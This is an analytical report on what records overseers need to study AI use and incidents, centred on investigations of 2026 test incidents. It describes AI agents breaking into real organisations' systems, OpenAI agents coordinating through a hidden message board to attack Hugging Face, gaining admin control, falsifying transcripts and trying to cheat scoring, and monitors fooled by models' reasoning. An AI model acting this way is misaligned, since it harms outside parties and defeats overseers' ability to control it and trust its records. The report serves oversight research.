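The WildChat paper warns that many of its users probably work in computing, because the service was hosted on Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers. Users did not need an account, which may have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. Automated filters classed about a tenth of the users' messages as toxic. LMSYS-Chat-1M draws heavily on hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test new models, and their questions differ from those of people who need an answer. Both collections also predate most of today's agents,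 so they contain little evidence of what happens when a model can send emails or delete files.

Williams and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between public and private data. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were less accurate with the public WildChat data than with OpenAI's own conversations, but still informative. Other public sources can be more misleading. In 2025, a ranking in *Harvard Business Review*, based on posts in online forums, put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. OpenAI's economists and academic partners then examined ChatGPT's records and found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. People are more likely to post about getting help from a chatbot during a divorce than about using one to shorten an email.

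Even so, the forum posts described a real kind of use. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week at the time, so 1.9% is about 340 million a week. Overseers can learn from forum posts that a kind of use deserves study, but not how common it is.

Researchers can correct public data for some of these differences if companies publish the right totals. Suppose a failure occurs in 5 of every 1,000 conversations about relationships and in 1 of every 1,000 others. If conversations about relationships make up 10% of a public collection, the failure rate there is 1.4 per 1,000. If a company reveals that they make up 2% of real use, researchers can reweight the two groups and get 1.08. The correction works only if people who discuss relationships in the public collection resemble those who do so elsewhere.

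Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories, which many services let users download. Donors can also tell researchers their age, why they asked a question and what they did with the answer. Company logs usually lack this information. But the samples are much smaller, and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If 500 people donate 200 conversations each and the correlation within a person's history is 0.05, the 100,000 conversations provide about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. People with embarrassing or illegal conversations will also be less willing to donate, so the method suits research on ordinary advice better than research on crime.

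### What can regulators demand?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documents that developers must keep, as well as any other information it needs to check whether they comply. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an API or by other means, including access to source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's incident-reporting rules.

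These powers are better suited to examining a model than its use. The documents that developers must keep cover matters such as the model's design, training and testing, but not its conversations with users. To obtain usage records, the office would have to explain why it needs them to check compliance. It also can't obtain records that a developer has deleted or never received, which include those of much business traffic and most private use of open-weight models.

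The office's investigation into OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion gives it an early chance to seek the underlying records rather than rely on the company's account. The office will also need people who can interpret those records, and METR already gives it technical assistance.

US authorities receive less data. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not the records behind them. Congress could demand more through a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents. After METR's November assessment, Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena can produce evidence about one question, but it is poorly suited to collecting data every month.

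### Linking records that different organisations hold

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should regularly collect and connect data on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Sidhu and colleagues later found that no single actor can see every sign of harm, which strengthens this argument.

Suppose 40 clinics use the same AI tool to look for fractures, and an update raises the share it misses from 2% to 3%. Detecting this at the usual statistical standards takes about 3,900 scans of fractures from before the update and as many from after it. A clinic that sees 100 fractures a month would need more than three years of data from each period. If the 40 clinics pooled their scans, they would need about a month from each.

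The government could do this without any transcripts, using the date of the update from the developer, a list of clinics from the software firm, and the final diagnoses from the clinics. If some clinics kept the old version for a while, analysts could also compare the two groups and rule out other causes, such as a change in how doctors confirm a fracture. By linking these few fields, analysts could answer a question that they couldn't answer with a much larger collection of chat logs, because the logs don't include the diagnoses.

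Those fields are hard to agree on before anyone knows which failures to look for. The firms would have to record model versions and dates in the same way, and the clinics their final diagnoses in a form that others can match. Governments would also have to protect the linked records, which may identify patients even without their names.

### The companies' reasons for keeping data private

Companies have good reasons not to share everything with outside overseers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Users' privacy and contracts with business customers also limit what a company can share.

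The privacy objection is strongest against copying data to an outsider's computers. An overseer can often have the data's holder run the analysis instead. In the FDA's Sentinel System, insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the agency's analyses and return mostly summary results. An AI company could run an evaluator's classifier on a random sample of conversations and return only the counts. The evaluator would still need to check some of the results by hand. By reading 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations in a secure room, the evaluator could estimate, to within about seven percentage points, what share were flagged correctly. Reading a sample of unflagged conversations would help show what the classifier misses.

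Statistical agencies already let approved researchers analyse confidential tax and census records in secure facilities, and check the results for private information before releasing them. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it does not cover AI models as such. A similar right to request chatbot data would let researchers, rather than the company, choose the questions. Providing this access would also cost money, and a small developer might struggle to run a secure facility.

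Contracts are a weaker obstacle in the long run, because companies can write new ones. A developer could ask business customers to permit confidential audits of a small random sample. Some would refuse, so the sample would underrepresent the most cautious industries unless a regulator required everyone to permit audits.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. CNA reports that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. This is plainly true of research methods, as the November assessment showed, but much less true of failures in ordinary use. A competitor could learn a lot from the details of how Anthropic trains a model, but little from how many times per million tasks Claude deletes the wrong file, though publishing that number might embarrass the company.

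A company could also give the full evidence to a regulator or a second evaluator and release a redacted version to the public. Readers of METR's assessment would then have two independent judgements. In October 2026, METR proposed that evaluators be able to interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose any limits on their access. These measures wouldn't require a company to publish its secrets, but they would make it harder to hide that an evaluator had asked for something and not received it.

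## Are the records enough to work out what happened in an incident?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to work out how their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both cases happened in testing rather than customer use, so the companies held nearly all the records, including full transcripts with the chain of thought. After a failure in customer use, investigators would usually have much less, because retention periods are often short and several companies may each hold part of the record. The two investigations therefore show how much a company can reconstruct when it holds nearly all the records.

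### Anthropic's search of its own tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, staff found three incidents.

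In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The incidents involved six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise.

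Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the transcripts, these break-ins might never have been discovered. The earliest dated from April, so a 30-day storage limit would have erased the evidence before anyone looked for it.

Anthropic later disclosed that this scan had been incomplete. To save time, staff had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of tests that also had internet access. METR's investigation was useful even before it began, because gathering transcripts for it in August led staff to discover the gap. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems.

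Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is limited evidence that the scan catches most of them. A scan that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before it began the wider search, so they were not a blind test. No model read the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. If a model had damaged one of Anthropic's internal systems without touching the internet, this search would probably have missed it. Anthropic could measure how much such a scan misses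 by planting invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan catches.

### How rare were the break-ins?

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though Anthropic had found one more bad run, because the wider scan added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which a break-in was very unlikely. Most of those transcripts probably involved neither an instruction to attack something nor an open connection.

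Even 141,006 may be too large a denominator, because it includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not the connection was open. If it was open in only 2,000 of them, the rate among those runs would be about 1 in 330.

The rate can be high under some conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test, in ways that affected real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11–35%). The figure covers one model and one exercise, and it includes actions other than break-ins.

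The 21% figure is most relevant to an overseer deciding whether it is safe to run attack exercises with an open connection. The 1 in 69 million figure is how often Anthropic found such an event in a very mixed collection of its own records. Neither figure measures how often Claude fails for customers, who rarely ask it to attack anything and who use versions with additional safeguards.

The numerator is also uncertain. Four of Anthropic's seven runs involved the same model, exercise and victim, so together they provide little more information than one run would.

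### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was far more complicated. In early July, the company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat.

The agents found that they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's servers, and reach the internet through it. OpenAI calculated that 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages had never been solved by any model. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

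Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. Both companies had strong evidence of an intrusion, but they could identify the attacker only by comparing records.

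OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

### Three visits to OpenAI

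The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had originally planned a single visit of two days.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated share of the agents' activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Not known at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% |

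Many of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Once the investigators had put the fragments back together, they had more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This method is good for confirming what the company already suspects, but it can miss activity that nobody thought to search for. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board.

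Wijk and colleagues could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts because the message board was a separate record of the same events. They picked 100 messages at random and had AI models search the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. In the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of them. OpenAI later traced three more, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

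With the larger collection, the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six of the other seven. The 95% interval around 93% runs from about 86% to 97%. Other overseers could use the same method to check logs that a company believes are complete. An investigator can pick random events from an independent record, such as a supplier's list of orders, and see how many appear in the logs.

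The check can't detect activity that left no trace on the message board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but the investigators did not examine this figure closely. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services.

### Gaps inside the transcripts

OpenAI gave approximate start and end times for each transcript but not the time of each action, which it said would take too long to recover. Wijk and colleagues estimated those times by finding moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and assuming that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 15:00 at step 200, they placed step 150 at 14:30, although one slow command might have taken most of that hour.

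The investigators checked these estimates partly against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved, and found them quite accurate in most cases. The estimates are good enough to chart how the attack grew from hour to hour, but less reliable for establishing which of two agents acted first. In one case, three agents appeared to have made a discovery before the agent that announced it to the others, but the investigators could not rule out a timing error.

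Some activity was missing from the transcripts. When an agent's virtual computer reset itself, the transcript lost whatever had happened just before. The investigators estimated that resets erased about 3–4% of what these agents did after they first found the message board. An unknown share of transcripts also ended too early. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once, and the investigators do not know why.

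Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the two concern different runs or different logs. In METR's catalogue of earlier cases, no agent had erased evidence from its transcripts. But with agents as capable as these, investigators need to compare transcripts with separate records, such as the logs of the servers that an agent contacted.

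### What lay outside the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions the two sides had agreed on. The questions covered the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The investigators did not assess why the safeguards failed, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

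These limits matter more than the missing 10% of activity. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would need to know what staff knew in May and June, and could not learn that from the outside investigation. OpenAI published its own account of those months on the same day, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen it in advance and did not check it.

The investigators also had no access to the main model, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution because the model had just helped break into another company. But it meant that the investigators could only read what the model had done, not test what it would have done if, for example, another agent had objected to the attack.

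Readers of the published report see less than the investigators did. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They also acknowledged that a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

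Even with so many records, the two accounts differ on some details. The investigators wrote that on the morning of 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials and shared them. OpenAI put the number at 14. The difference may come from how each side counted, and it has little effect on the overall account of the attack. Still, a reconstruction that looks precise can contain errors that only a second one reveals.

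### Can AI models read the transcripts?

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If the average was 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read an average transcript and nearly 100 years of full-time work to read all 1,300.

Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the whole collection twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time and rating what they found. Other agents then summarised the results. The investigators read selected passages themselves and tried to check the most important claims.

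The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified entries missed those of the agent that had started the main message board. In a search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the AI readers returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

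Small changes in the question also had a large effect on the results. In the final search, the AI readers classed at least 20% of agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of cheating the scoring, gave a figure of about 50%. Human reviewers would also have to decide what counts, but they could discuss borderline cases as they arose, whereas an AI reader may apply an unintended interpretation to the whole collection.

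The investigators worried most that the AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it a routine diagnostic. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

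Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after the fact, would have caught its three main incidents. They missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site and 15 real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. The monitors caught the other two incidents, and a separate Anthropic system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

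People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the model's alignment. After reading the same transcripts more thoroughly and running some experiments, Anthropic concluded in a second report that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

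Overseers could reduce this bias by having one AI reader examine only the actions and their results, while another also sees the reasoning. If they disagree about whether an action was harmful, a person could review the case. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them about the others, though they saw no specific sign that it had. Using a model from a different developer would help with this problem.

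AI readers are more trustworthy when they find something than when they find nothing, because a positive finding is easier to check. If an AI reader flags a transcript in which an agent planned to evade a security check, a person can confirm it in minutes. Confirming that almost no agents tried to deceive humans would require reading every transcript or measuring how many known cases the AI reader misses. The investigators' evidence that agents cooperated on a large scale is therefore strong, but their finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is much less certain.

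### The warnings that OpenAI already had

OpenAI's own staff discovered the message boards. Agents in training began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

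A week later, the agents' activity took Artifactory offline. Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they rebuilt it, removed some of the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board at the time. Agents were exchanging messages again the day after testing resumed, and the first break-in at Hugging Face followed on 11 July, two weeks after the alarm about the network scan.

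In this case, the data were available, a monitor had flagged them, and people had read enough to identify the cause, but they misjudged what it meant. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing. But engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, and catching one past case does not show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in a normal week. Staff who receive too many false alarms may ignore a real one.

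A change to OpenAI's procedures may matter more than the monitor. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call in June would probably have had to pause the test, because their investigation had confirmed that the alarm was real.

### Is the problem too little data or too little reading?

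Inside the two companies, the main problem was a lack of attention to the data they already had. Anthropic had stored the transcripts of the January break-in for months before anyone examined them. OpenAI had an alarm and a correct diagnosis two weeks before the attack. Keeping more logs would not have helped either company react sooner.

Close reading is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, partly because they searched the collection so many times. At the same price, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage flagged would cost about $2.8 billion. Those transcripts may be much shorter, and AI models will get cheaper, but companies will still have to use a quick filter to choose which records to read closely, and nobody will read the ones it misses.

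The outside investigators' first problem, however, was access to records. They had 285 transcripts, which did not cover all the agents, so they could not tell what the missing agents were doing. On 3 August they asked OpenAI for a wider set of records, but the company chose to go ahead with the existing ones because assembling more would take substantial time. The investigators' next draft warned that they could be missing important events. After OpenAI supplied the larger set, they could establish who had written and read many of the messages, and they used this to work out how the agents' joint projects had developed.

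The investigators had more data on their third visit than on their second, but they also had other advantages. OpenAI had more than doubled the speed at which they could run their AI readers, and they found the falsified entries by following up an earlier search. They still ran out of time to study much of the output from three of the twelve searches. The records were now nearly complete, so for questions within the investigators' scope, the main limit was how much they could read.

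More reading could not fill the other gaps, because the investigators did not have the main model, records from outside the agreed dates, or anything the resets had erased. Investigators of customer use would often face larger gaps of the same kind. In those cases, spending money on better AI readers would achieve little until someone had secured the records.

METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents could show what happens when an outsider has more access and more time. Anthropic says the initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

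METR's other recent work on Anthropic is no substitute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating is also separate from its work on the incidents. For now, most of what outsiders know about the four break-ins comes from Anthropic, which has already changed its interpretation of them once.

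## Can records show why a model acted, and what it will do next?

An investigator with every transcript of an incident can establish what the model did. To explain that action or predict the next one, the investigator also needs to know what the model would have done in a different situation, and the transcripts cover only the situation that occurred.

Suppose two purchasing agents have each placed 10,000 toner orders. Agent A buys the cheapest cartridge that fits. Agent B buys from whichever supplier pays the agent's maker a commission. That supplier has always been the cheapest so far, and the two agents' orders are identical. When the supplier raises its prices, A will switch suppliers and B won't.

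An overseer might initially think there is a 1% chance that an agent is like B. Evidence changes that estimate only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Every order before the price rise is equally likely under both, so the chance is still 1% after 10,000 orders, or 10 million. A single order after the price rise would show which explanation is right. The rule of three doesn't help, because it bounds the failure rate only while conditions stay the same.

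Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report a similar case from the UK's AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and checked whether each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried, but Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that such an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. If the obstacles disappeared, the two models might behave very differently. A more detailed record already gave some evidence of this, since GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack and Opus 5.5 never did.

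### Aims and mistakes

An overseer who could watch an agent in every possible situation would know what it will do, but still might not know what it is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent's behaviour, π, as the product of what it wants (a reward function, R) and the way it turns wants into actions (a planner, p):

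p(R) = π

The observer sees only the agent's policy π, which is how it behaves in each situation. For any reward function R, some planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions, produces exactly that behaviour. Suppose an agent always buys the most expensive toner. Three explanations fit every order it will ever place: it wants expensive toner and is good at getting it, it wants cheap toner but reads the price list backwards, or it wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.

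Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. Any explanation must reproduce the agent's whole behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The "fixed habit" explanation needs only that program and a few lines telling the agent to ignore R, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. So are the explanations that treat the agent as perfectly competent or perfectly perverse. The true account, with particular wishes and particular mistakes, may well be longer, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose it.

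Which explanation is correct matters when engineers repair the agent. If they fix how it reads prices, it will start buying cheap toner if that was its goal, but it will keep buying expensive toner if its goal was to do so.

This result applies to observers who assume nothing about how the agent works, and overseers usually know a good deal. For example, if the agent answers questions about prices correctly, it probably isn't reading them backwards. People use such assumptions all the time to infer each other's wishes, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the assumptions can't come from the behaviour alone.

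Varied data also narrow the possible explanations for a model's behavior. An overseer who had records of orders placed while prices were changing could soon tell whether an agent was basing its orders on commissions. A thousand records from unusual conditions may be more useful than a million routine ones, but nobody can be sure that the records include the condition that matters.

### Anthropic's second look

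Anthropic faced such a choice over the break-ins during its tests. In September 2026 it stopped taking at face value the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, mainly because of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had classified only about 1% that way, attributed 72% to the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence, but it seldom did so during the task.

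The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the plan to upload the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Someone who read only the later part of the transcript could easily take the model's belief for an honest mistake, but the earlier answers suggest that it recognised the danger when it chose the plan.

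Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity with natural language autoencoders, tools that translate this activity into written descriptions. The model described its environment as simulated at 234 points. At 44 of them (19%), the tools' descriptions indicated that the environment was real, though the model had not written this. The descriptions can include made-up content, and Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own.

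The company now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards whatever let the models continue. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading.

### Replaying a run with altered evidence

The most informative of Anthropic's methods was resampling, which turns a single recorded run into an experiment:

1. The researchers choose a point in the transcript just before the action they want to explain.
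2. They cut the transcript there and give the model everything it had seen up to that point.
3. In some copies they change one thing, such as adding a sign that the internet connection is real. They leave other copies unchanged.
4. They let the model continue many times from each version, since its choices are partly random. If a replay runs for several steps, another model simulates the tools' responses.
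5. A grader, also an AI model, counts how often the harmful action occurs in each version.

A log can't provide the comparison in the last step. Runs where a model happened to see strong evidence of the real internet would also differ in their tasks, their length and what the model had already done, and any of these could explain a difference in behaviour. The replays share everything up to the edit, so if the harmful action becomes much rarer afterwards, the edit is the cause, unless the drop is due to chance.

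| Model and situation | What the researchers added | How often the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to settle on the malicious package | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, having just found a real company's website | Nothing | 69% |
| | A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
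| | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

When Mythos 5 saw signs that its connection was real, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead with the attack just as often as before. If a mistaken belief that the target was simulated had been driving the attacks, weakening that belief should have reduced them. Telling the model plainly that the connection was real did stop the original plan, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

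Opus 4.7 acted similarly for a different reason. It accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Further proof that the company existed therefore made no difference, but signs that it lacked permission did. A developer who knows this can state the limits of each task explicitly, but that may not be enough for Mythos 5.

Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read before acting, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to keep going.

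Replays can also show that a recorded outcome was lucky. In another of the incidents, an internal research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each such stretch, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within ten stretches. But if it behaved according to the same habits in every stretch, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

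The edits used in resampling may look artificial to the model. A replay that starts late in a run also includes the harmful steps the model has already taken, which may make it more likely to continue. With only 50 replays of each version, chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, so small effects are easy to miss. The results also apply only to one model at one point in one task.

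To use this method, investigators need the exact text the model received, the model's settings and the model itself. A log of actions and times is no use for this, and neither is a full transcript if the developer has retired the model or made it inaccessible, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The UK institute's replays

AISI reported an incident of its own in August. AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two cybersecurity exercises, according to an extract from the report that the programmer Simon Willison published. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. At that stage, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

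Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this in October with replays. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers generated such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate runs, the researchers gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack was within the task and whether it would harm a real person.

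With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every replay. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4–30%).

These results suggest that knowing the facts would not have stopped the model. They also show that an overseer can't find out what a model will do by asking it. Five of the other six models tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The finding depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted inconsistently with their answers.

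Mythos 5's arguments about the maintainer were often poor. The project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often inferred from it that the maintainer must be an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

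Anthropic replayed the same incident and got a somewhat different result. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that adding a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack began cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. The two results probably differ because the teams restarted the run at different points and worded their additions differently. Three other models began the attack in 0–13% of replays from one such point, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

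### How much does written reasoning reveal?

Researchers had reasons to distrust the chain of thought before these incidents. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models also leave out important considerations. In AISI's replays, explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

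Models' answers to direct questions also depend on who they think will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to Anthropic, and in 27% when it believed operators would not read them. When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It retracted the acknowledgment in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

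The model's reasoning misled the Anthropic monitor that missed the PyPI incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the internal research model's incident, the monitor flagged none of the actions or results, and it would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

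Both teams still rely heavily on models' written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it crucial to understanding their incident at all, and Anthropic trusts it more than interpretability or resampling because researchers have more experience with it. Written reasoning seems most useful as a source of explanations to test. Without the transcripts, nobody would have thought to ask whether a belief in a simulation drove the attacks.

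### Tests that models recognise

Replays and simulated exercises are tests, so evaluation awareness can distort their results in either direction. A model may look worse than it would be in real use if it attacks because it thinks its surroundings are fake, or better if it holds back because it suspects its conduct is being tested.

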